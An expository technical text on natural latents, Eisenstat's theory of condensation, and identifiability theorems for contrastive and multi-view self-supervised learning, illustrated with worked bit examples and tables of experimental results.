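The example also depends on equilibrium. If someone heats one end of the box, distant chunks have different temperatures, and one chunk's temperature may not be recoverable from the other's. The 2020 definition still applies, because it gives each chunk its own summary. Physicists also describe such a gas by its local temperature and density. A physicist replying to the 2023 critique gave a further reason for this, which is that the future of these quantities depends only on their present values, so they can be predicted without tracking the molecules. The natural latent conditions don't require that kind of predictability.

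## How the choice and grouping of observables changes the latent

Two agents can agree on every probability and still get different natural latents if they divide the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell say it is crucial that the agents, Alice and Bob, can agree, or come to agree, on some way to break X into separate observables. Their theorem needs just one pair of observables that both agents recognise, and its guarantee holds only for that pair.

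Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = (A, B), X2 = (A, B), X3 = (A, C).

Treated as three separate observables, X1, X2 and X3 have no exact natural latent under strong redundancy, which requires each observable to determine the latent by itself. X1 and X3 share only A, so every exact redund is a function of A. But X1 and X2 still share B given A, so A has a mediation error of 1 bit. Under weak redundancy, which requires any two of the three observables to determine the latent, (A, B) is an exact natural latent. Any two observables include X1 or X2, each of which contains both bits, and mediation holds because only C remains uncertain given A and B.

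Grouping the observables into pairs changes the answer again.

| Observables | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 with strong redundancy | none |
| X1, X2, X3 with weak redundancy | (A, B) |
| (X1, X2) and X3 | A |
| X1 and (X2, X3) | (A, B) |
| X2 and (X1, X3) | (A, B) |

The groups share B only if X1 and X2 are in different groups. So if Alice groups X1 with X2 while Bob groups X2 with X3, his latent determines hers, but hers leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about his because it omits B.

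Two groupings of the same observables can give latents that carry no information about each other. Suppose a photographer takes one picture of each of two people on each of two days. Each picture reveals one bit about the person and one bit about that day's weather, and the two people's bits and the two days' bits are all independent. If Alice sorts the pictures into an album for each person, both albums show the weather on both days, so her natural latent is the weather. If Bob makes an album for each day, both albums show both people, so his natural latent is the people. Each latent is exact and has 2 bits of entropy.

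### Rules for regrouping

For a fixed latent Λ, the mediation error is Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ). Merging X1 and X2 replaces H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) with H(X1,X2|Λ), which lowers the error by I(X1;X2|Λ). Adding an observable W raises it by I(W;X|Λ). Splitting an observable reverses the effect of merging, and dropping one reverses the effect of adding it.

Merging X1 and X2 helps with strong redundancy, because Λ then has to be recoverable from the pair rather than from each one alone, and extra data can't increase conditional entropy. Merging can hurt weak redundancy, because leaving out the merged observable removes both X1 and X2. The table applies to the deterministic form of each condition and to the largest redundancy error among the observables.

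| Change | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two observables | same or lower | same or lower | same or higher |
| Split an observable | same or higher | same or higher | same or lower |
| Add an observable | same or higher | same or higher | same or lower |
| Drop an observable | same or lower | same or lower | same or higher |

If a set of observables has an exact strong natural latent, merging them does not change it, as long as at least two groups remain. The latent still meets both conditions after the merging, and exact natural latents are unique apart from relabelling. The three observables above gave different latents in different groupings only because they had no strong natural latent.

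Dropping observables also preserves an exact strong natural latent, as long as at least two remain. Adding an observable therefore either leaves the latent unchanged or destroys it, because any exact strong natural latent over the enlarged set is also natural over the original set, and so is the same latent. Even adding a constant observable destroys every strong natural latent that isn't itself constant, because a constant observable carries no information about the latent.

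A weak natural latent is still a weak natural latent after a constant observable is added, but adding a more informative observable can make the latent contain more information. For example, X1 and X3 alone have the natural latent A, and adding X2 gives (A, B). If exact weak natural latents exist before and after an observable is added, the new latent always determines the old one, because the new latent still mediates between the original observables.

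Entropies depend only on probabilities, so relabelling the values of each observable separately changes nothing, provided different values keep different labels. Recording an observable more coarsely can raise the redundancy errors, but it can't raise the mediation error.

Relabelling can change which latents are natural if it mixes the observables. Suppose Alice records the two bits of the noisy copy, X and Y, while Bob records X and whether Y matches X. They have the same information, since each could reconstruct the other's record. But Bob's two observables are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for them. It is not one for Alice's observables, because they share 0.531 bits of information.

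### A separate latent for every subset

A common objection is that there are too many possible sets of observables. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets with at least two members. The dogs in each subset share whatever all dogs have in common, but they may also share something else, such as being grey and having three legs. No learner could store a latent for every subset, and the two conditions don't determine which latents to learn.

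The rule for dropping observables removes part of this problem. If all the dogs have an exact strong natural latent, it is also the natural latent of every subset with at least two dogs, so the million subsets share one latent. Subsets have their own latents only where there is additional structure. For example, let X1 and X2 be two dogs of one breed and X3 a dog of another. Let A be a trait of dogs in general, B a trait of the first breed, and C a trait of the second. Then the pair {X1, X2} has the latent (A, B), while the pairs {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} have only A.

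Traits used to select a subset of dogs also contribute nothing to a latent, because they have zero entropy within that subset. If someone picks only three-legged grey dogs, each dog is certain to have three legs and be grey. Three-legged dogs may still share something uncertain, such as a way of walking, and that would be an extra latent. Real animals fall into many overlapping groups, so many candidate latents remain.

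Wentworth and Lorell had already noticed that we can't learn the general properties of dogs from one dog, because that dog might have three legs. They therefore used large random sets of dogs as the observables, without sorting them by breed. By the rule for merging, the latent includes facts about poodles if both sets contain many poodles, but not if every poodle is in one set, because then those facts can be learned only from that set.

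Wentworth replied to a closely related complaint, that agents end up with latents nested inside latents and should ignore nearly all of them. He said that different latents are natural over different parts of the world, some much larger than others. The features all cats share are spread over cats everywhere, while the details of one cat's genome are spread only over that cat's cells. A latent spread over more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent has particular information, such as that it will often be near that cat.

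This gives a sensible reason to learn about dogs before three-legged grey dogs, but it does not determine which latents an agent needs. The person who made the complaint replied that a mouse has to avoid the cat in front of it, and that the features shared by cats worldwide may matter less than cats' combined effect on an ecosystem. Wentworth's exception for nearby or frequently met things covers the mouse's case, but it makes the ranking depend on who is learning. The ranking also relies on volume in space and time, which is not part of the mediation and redundancy conditions. This is an additional assumption about relevance that no theorem yet connects to the two conditions.

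### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives every nonempty set J of observables its own latent ΛJ, which avoids having to choose a subset. J is the scope of ΛJ. Most of these latents are normally constants. The only requirement is that each Xi can be recovered exactly from the latents whose scope includes it.

In his review *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text in total as possible. A notebook tagged with two questions should contain what their answers share, since the clerk would otherwise fetch the same material twice. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, a separate notebook for each question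 would always be the best arrangement.

The observables play the part of the questions. Someone who asks about a set I of observables has to read every latent whose scope overlaps I. The conditioned score is the cost of this in bits:

S(I) = Σ H(ΛJ | all ΛK with K a larger set containing J), with the sum over every J that overlaps I.

Each latent is scored conditional on the latents with wider scopes, because anyone who reads ΛJ also reads those. The score is at least H(XI), the joint entropy of the observables in I, because the latents that someone reads determine those observables.

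Here are four arrangements for the bits A, B and C:

- **Raw:** each observable is stored whole under its own scope.
- **B stored twice:** A has scope {1,2,3}, C has scope {3}, and there are separate copies of B under {1} and {2}.
- **B too wide:** (A, B) has scope {1,2,3} and C has scope {3}.
- **Matched:** A has scope {1,2,3}, B has scope {1,2} and C has scope {3}.

| Observables asked about | Joint entropy | Raw | B stored twice | B too wide | Matched |
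|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X1, X2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| X1, X3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

X2 has the same scores as X1, and X2 with X3 has the same scores as X1 with X3. Only the matched arrangement has the lowest possible score in every row. Storing B twice adds a bit whenever someone asks about X1 and X2 together, and this bit is the mediation error of A. Giving B too wide a scope adds a bit when someone asks only about X3, and this bit is the redundancy error of (A, B).

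### Perfect scores and agreement

A condensation is perfect if S(I) = H(XI) for every I. The conditions for this are easiest to see from a formula in *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026), which splits the excess into two parts. If L(I) stands for all the latents whose scope overlaps I, then

S(I) − H(XI) = D(P(L(I)) ‖ ∏ P(ΛJ | latents with wider scopes containing J)) + H(L(I) | XI).

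The first part is the error of a diagram in which arrows run to each latent from every latent whose scope contains its own. The second is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once someone knows the observables in question. Neither part can be negative, so a perfect score requires both to be zero for every I. Eisenstat's theorem puts this as two conditions:

- ΛJ is a function of Xi for every observable i in J.
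- The latents satisfy the diagram exactly.

The first condition is strong redundancy, applied to each latent over its own scope.

Two perfect condensations of the same observables can have different individual latents, but corresponding collections of those latents must contain the same information. In the matched arrangement, we could replace B with a bit D that records whether A and B differ. Like B, D is a function of X1 and of X2 and is independent of A, so the score stays perfect. B and D are independent, but (A, B) and (A, D) contain the same information. In general, ΛJ together with all the latents whose scopes contain J determines the corresponding collection in any other perfect condensation.

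The central theorem about natural latents, that a mediator determines every redund, gives a short proof that a latent ΛJ in Alice's condensation is a function of the latents in Bob's condensation whose scopes contain all of J. ΛJ is a function of each observable in J, so it is also a function of Bob's latents that contribute to that observable. For any two observables in J, Bob's two collections of contributing latents are independent given the latents they share. The shared latents are therefore a mediator between the collections and ΛJ is a redund, so ΛJ is a function of the shared latents. Repeating this for the other observables in J leaves only Bob's latents whose scopes contain all of J.

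Eisenstat proved a more general theorem for imperfect scores. Because information may have leaked into neighbouring latents, the theorem lets Bob use a somewhat larger collection of latents to recover what Alice has stored in one place.

### From condensations to natural latents and back

In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (March 2026), Gillen and Chiang connect the two theories through a bound on the excess S(I) − H(XI). If the excess is at most ε for every I, then for any set of observables, all the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent over that set, with both errors at most ε.

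Weak redundancy holds because each collected latent contributes to at least two observables in the set, so it can still be recovered when any one observable is left out. Mediation holds because each remaining latent contributes to at most one observable in the set, and these latents are nearly independent given the collection. For the matched arrangement and all three observables, the collection is again A and B.

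To get a strong natural latent, we have to keep only the latents that contribute to every observable. The excess for single observables bounds the redundancy error of these shared latents by ε. The shared latents also mediate if they nearly determine the rest of the collection, meaning there is little structure at lower levels. If they leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about the rest, the mediation error for k observables is at most ε + (k − 1)δ. For X1, X2 and X3, the only shared latent is A, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about B, so it doesn't nearly determine the rest. For X1 and X2 alone, the requirement is met because A and B both contribute to both observables.

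In the other direction, a strong natural latent with errors of at most ε always yields a condensation with an excess of at most 2ε. Give Λ the scope of all the observables, store each Xi under its own scope, and make every other latent constant. The score is then

S(I) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(XI|Λ) + ε = H(XI) + H(Λ|XI) + ε ≤ H(XI) + 2ε,

where the sum is over the observables in I. The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. Gillen and Chiang conclude that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations, with a single latent at the top.

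A perfect condensation also gives the natural latent for every way of dividing the observables into two groups. This natural latent consists of the latents whose scopes include observables from both groups. It is A alone if X1 is grouped with X2, and A and B together if X2 is grouped with X3. In the photography example, the scope of each person's bit is that person's two pictures, and the scope of each day's bit is that day's two pictures. Alice and Bob would choose the same condensation of the four pictures and could derive each other's latents from it, even though they sort the pictures into different albums.

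### Where no good condensation exists

Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, as with two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that can be recovered from each of two observables is constant. Each bit must therefore be stored under its own scope, and retrieving all three takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2 bits. The record of all three bits is still an exact weak natural latent, because any two determine the third. So weak natural latents can exist without a good condensation, although a good condensation always yields them.

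Condensation also shares the main difficulty of strong redundancy. If 1,000 coin flips have the first four binary digits of the coin's bias as a common latent, a query about a single flip takes about 4.7 bits, although a flip has only 1 bit of entropy. Gillen and Chiang describe a more favourable case with 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One point shows fairly accurately where its cluster is centred, so a model with latents for the groups, the clusters and their common shape scores reasonably well, though not perfectly.

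Almost perfect condensation, a later variant, only requires a latent to be recoverable from sets containing more than a certain number of the observables in its scope. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that low scores imply the variant's requirements on recovery and independence. The converse holds only with a stronger recovery requirement, because a latent can satisfy the relaxed one and still make the score high for small sets of observables.

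When no arrangement scores well on every question, the choice depends on which questions people ask. If the matched arrangement were unavailable, storing B twice would suit someone who mostly asks about X3, and giving B too wide a scope would suit someone who mostly asks about X1 and X2 together. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the general aim local relevance, which means that someone can answer a typical question by retrieving a small part of the information. A perfect condensation achieves this without assuming which questions are typical, because it is the best arrangement for every question.

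### The list of observables

Condensation still starts from a fixed list of observables and their joint distribution. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables". Demski explains that this is partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He suggests reading them as questions of interest, which may concern concepts someone already has. But the agreement theorem compares condensations of the same given variables, so it doesn't cover the case where Alice records X and Y while Bob records X and whether Y matches X.

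A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post described the same problem as a circularity. If we need the set of all dogs to define the concept "dog", we already have the concept. The commenter argued that looking for clusters of similar things doesn't avoid this, because someone first has to choose to compare genomes, fur or barking instead of countless other features. Condensation also needs a list of variables in which the animals already appear, although it needs no separate decision about which animals to group together.

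The experiments in *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) show how much can depend on the list of observables. Kirchner extracted features from language models and tested whether storing them as shared latents gave a lower score than storing every piece of text raw. The observables were positions in a short passage. For eight-word openings of children's stories, some features saved bits. The best one detected "once upon a time there was a", which occurs at the same positions in many stories. For random 12-token passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of raw storage.

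Kirchner concludes only that random passages have no shared concepts tied to particular positions. Ordinary text may still have shared concepts. Using phrases and clauses as the observables might reveal more, but Kirchner has not tried it. The experiments also didn't test whether two good condensations of the same text agree.

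## Shared content in data seen through several views

In self-supervised learning, researchers often create the second observable. They take an unlabelled photograph, make a cropped and recoloured copy, and train a neural network, called an encoder, to produce the same output for both. The two pictures are "views" of one thing, as are a photograph and its caption, or a film and its soundtrack.

If matching were the only goal, the encoder could give every picture the same output. Contrastive learning prevents this by also training the encoder to give unrelated pictures different outputs. With enough unrelated pictures, this has nearly the same effect as maximising the entropy of the output. An output that either view determines is a redund, so this kind of training resembles a search for the largest redund.

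### Content, style and the theorem of 2021

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when the search succeeds. In their model, a picture is x = f(c, s) and its altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). The content c consists of the variables that the alteration never changes, and the style s consists of those it may change. If someone recolours a photograph of a dog, the breed is content and the colour of the coat is style.

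An encoder block-identifies the content if its output is h(c) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all the information in the content and nothing else, although it may mix the individual content variables.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each picture determines its content and style.
- Content and style are continuous, with a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. They may depend on each other.
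- Every style variable has a positive probability of changing, and the change can reach any value close to the old one.
- The number of content variables, n, is known.

The encoder g is a smooth function from pictures to points in the n-dimensional unit cube, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term penalises outputs that don't match. H is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. In the unit cube, H is at most zero and reaches zero only for a uniform distribution. The whole expression therefore can't be negative.

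The proof starts by constructing an encoder that reaches zero. It inverts f to find the content, then spreads the content evenly over the cube by replacing each content variable's value with its percentile given any variables before it. The encoder's outputs for the two views match because both views have the same content.

Any other minimiser must also reach zero, so its outputs match with probability 1 and are uniform. The outputs can't depend on style, because then some small style changes that occur with positive probability would alter them. They are therefore a function of the content alone. The last step shows that any smooth function turning the content's density into a uniform one must be invertible.

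That last step depends on the encoder being smooth. Suppose there is one content variable, uniform between 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 2c if c is below ½ and 2 − 2c otherwise. The outputs match and are uniform, so the expression is zero, but contents of 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6. The theorem excludes this encoder because it has a corner at ½. Rounding off the corner would crowd outputs near 1 and lower the entropy. Maximum differential entropy alone therefore doesn't guarantee the largest redund. Many neural networks, including those in the experiments below, use functions with corners, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

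### Tests on simulated data and rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables, mixed by a random neural network. They used R², the share of variance explained, to measure how well the encoder's output predicted each variable. R² for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 or less when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. In that case, much of the style can be predicted from the content alone, so the higher figure doesn't show that the encoder kept the style.

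The second test used Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered scenes that each contain an object from one of seven classes, such as a teapot, a cow or a hare. Ten numerical variables set the object's position and rotation, the spotlight's position, and three hues. Some variables depend on others. For example, hares tend to take on the colours of their surroundings. The researchers trained an encoder with eight outputs, either on ordinary image alterations or on scenes rendered again with some variables changed. The table gives a classifier's accuracy in predicting the object's class, and R² for the other variables.

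| Difference between the views | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| New positions and hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

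None of these changes affects an object's class, so the class should always count as content. But with small crops alone, the classifier did no better than chance among the seven classes, and the encoder kept only the background hue. Real alterations don't fit the model exactly. Colour distortion, for example, produces combinations of colours that no rendered scene contains, and the encoder may use whatever stays constant in them instead of the class. The class is also discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables.

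Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content variable, but their figures don't fully support this, because the output still predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. They also warn that whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as content. In medical imaging, for example, an alteration that changes a sign of disease would train the encoder to ignore that sign.

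### Pictures with captions

The 2021 model uses the same function f for both views, which suits a photograph and its copy but not a photograph and its caption. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) gives each view its own function and its own private variables, such as the camera angle for an image and the phrasing for a caption. It proves that two encoders, trained together in the same way, still block-identify the content. In the paper's simulations, R² was at least 0.95 for content and zero for the private variables.

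Daunhawer and colleagues then paired rendered scenes with captions. Each caption gave the content, which was the object's shape and rough position. It also named the object's colour, using a palette chosen at random from three, so the colour in the image didn't fully determine the word. The encoders captured shape and position well once they had three or four outputs, and also captured colour when they had more. The encoders mostly discarded the object's rotation and the background colour, but a classifier could still identify which of five types of phrasing the caption used 48–80% of the time. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete.

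They conclude that an encoder with no limit on its size can capture anything the views share, even if they share it only roughly. Similarly, in the 2021 simulations, an encoder with more outputs than content variables used the extra outputs for style.

### Many views that overlap in part

With more than two views, content depends on which views someone compares. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which shows only part of the patient's health. Their theory includes the two earlier theorems as special cases. Its running example has six latent variables and four views:

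| View | Latent variables it shows |
|---|---|
| X1 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z5 |
| X2 | z1, z2, z3, z5, z6 |
| X3 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z6 |
| X4 | z1, z2, z4, z5, z6 |

The content of all four views is (z1, z2), while the content of X1 and X2 is (z1, z2, z3, z5). Training separate encoders for every set of two or more views would mean training for 11 sets. Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough when combined with a list of which outputs to compare for each set. This version of the theorem doesn't require knowing the number of content variables in advance, because the optimisation favours solutions in which the views share as many outputs as possible. That optimisation is difficult in practice, and the main experiment on images and text assumed the researchers knew which variables were content.

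Someone who has identified two blocks of content can also identify their intersection. For example, they can isolate (z1, z2, z3) using the blocks for (X1, X2) and (X1, X3). They can isolate the rest of a block only if it is independent of the intersection.

With the four views, the latent again depends on the version of redundancy. (z1, z2) is the largest strong redund over all four, but it isn't a mediator, because X1 and X2 also share z3 and z5. Under weak redundancy, all six variables together form an exact natural latent, because any three views determine the variables and the variables determine every view.

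*DISCERN* (2026), a paper on medical data, points out that the content common to all views can omit a variable that only some of them share, even if that variable is evidence of disease. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves that the variables shared by each subset of data types are block-identifiable if private variables affect neither shared variables nor the private variables of another type. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) studies when a learner can recover shared variables from data that pair only two types at a time.

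### Where mediation can fail

The content in the 2021 theorem is an exact redund, because inverting f recovers it from either view. The proof also shows that any other redund is a function of the content. But the theorem doesn't require the views to be independent given the content. The altered copy usually keeps traces of the original style, which von Kügelgen and colleagues allow.

Suppose there is one style variable, which is normally distributed with variance 1 given the content, and that any added noise is independent and also has variance 1. The mediation error of the content is then I(s;s̃|c), where s and s̃ are the styles of the two views.

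| How the views get their style | Mediation error in bits |
|---|---|
| Each view draws its style independently, given the content | 0 |
| Each view adds its own noise to a common style | 0.208 |
| One view keeps the style and the other adds noise | 0.5 |
| As above, but the second view adds noise only three times in four | infinite |

The last error is infinite because the second view repeats every digit of a real number a quarter of the time. The 2021 simulations included this case, with style variables that changed with probability 0.75. The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly, even though the content had an infinite mediation error.

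The content is an exact natural latent only in the first row. The other rows have no exact natural latent, because the content is the largest exact redund and it fails to mediate. Half of the translation guarantee still holds in those rows. If Bob's latent explains all the dependence between the two views, the content is a function of Bob's latent.

The size of the encoder affects the balance between the two conditions. For discrete views, if Λ = g(X1) is the output for the first view, then

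I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(Λ;X2).

The usual contrastive objective raises a lower bound on the information that the two outputs share. If they shared all I(X1;X2) bits, Λ would be an exact mediator. To share that much, a large encoder may have to include style that can be only roughly inferred from the other view, which creates redundancy error. A small encoder that has room only for content avoids this error but leaves the dependence through style unexplained. This is consistent with the results on captions, where colour appeared in the output once the encoders had room for it.

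### Theories that assume independent views

Other theories of learning from several views do assume mediation. In co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, the two views of a web page might be its own words and the words in links to it. The original analysis assumed that either view determines the page's label and that the views are independent given the label. These assumptions make the label an exact natural latent.

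Von Kügelgen and colleagues distinguish two assumptions in later theories of self-supervised learning. Some theories assume that the views are approximately independent given the label, which makes the label an approximate mediator. Others assume that one view is approximately independent of the label given the other view. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu use an assumption of this kind in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020). If Λ is the label, this second assumption makes I(Λ;X2|X1) small, so it is stochastic redundancy and doesn't imply mediation.

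Karakasis and Saad describe two theories that combine mediation with exact recovery from each view. Lyu and colleagues assume that the common factor and the two private factors are mutually independent, and that each view determines its own factors. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos assume less, since they let private factors depend on the common factor and require each view to determine only the common factor. They also assume that the views are independent given that factor.

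In both theories, the common factor is an exact natural latent. Karakasis and Saad prove that any other variable that meets both conditions is an invertible function of it. This extends the uniqueness of exact natural latents to continuous variables, where entropy is infinite and can't be used to compare latents.

### Matching on a finite set of examples

All these theorems describe the full distribution, but an encoder is trained on only a finite set of examples. Suppose the two views are independent random noise and there are 1,000 training pairs. Flexible enough encoders could memorise the data and give both members of each pair the same arbitrary output. The outputs would match perfectly on the training pairs and could be well spread out, even though the views share nothing. On new pairs, the outputs would generally not match.

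Karakasis and Saad show that this problem affects a family of methods that look for strongly correlated functions of two views. In one version, based on a Gaussian kernel with no penalty on complicated functions, the correlation is exactly 1 for any data set of distinct examples. Requiring each output to reconstruct its own view doesn't solve the problem, because an encoder that memorises the examples can still give each one a different arbitrary output. This requirement also rewards the encoder for keeping private details.

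Karakasis and Sidiropoulos instead use the output from each view to reconstruct the other views. If the views are independent given the common factor, private details don't help with this, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping them. Their theorem also requires that every change in the common factor changes the average appearance of the views. Otherwise, an output could discard part of that factor without making the reconstruction worse. The guarantee still assumes unlimited data.

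### Separating the content variables

Block-identifiability doesn't separate the individual content variables. One encoder might output an object's horizontal and vertical positions, and another their sum and difference, which contain the same information. The mediation and redundancy conditions don't determine which to use either, because they fix an exact natural latent only up to relabelling.

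Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, separates the variables by deliberately adding noise to them. Each picture gets its own noise strength t, which the researcher records. The horizontal position might then vary between views with variance eᵗ and the vertical position with variance e²ᵗ, independently of each other. The covariance of their sum and difference, each divided by √2, is

½(eᵗ − e²ᵗ),

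which is −2.34 when t = 1. Only the original coordinates, apart from shifting, rescaling or reordering them, stay independent at every noise strength. Smith proves this for normally distributed content under further assumptions about the pictures, and reports nearly perfect recovery in simulations. Tests on simple images also improved the match between outputs and individual variables, but they relied on alterations designed around variables the researcher already knew.

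The method weakens redundancy because the positions now vary between views. The stable content is their average for each picture, and a single view gives only a noisy measurement of it.
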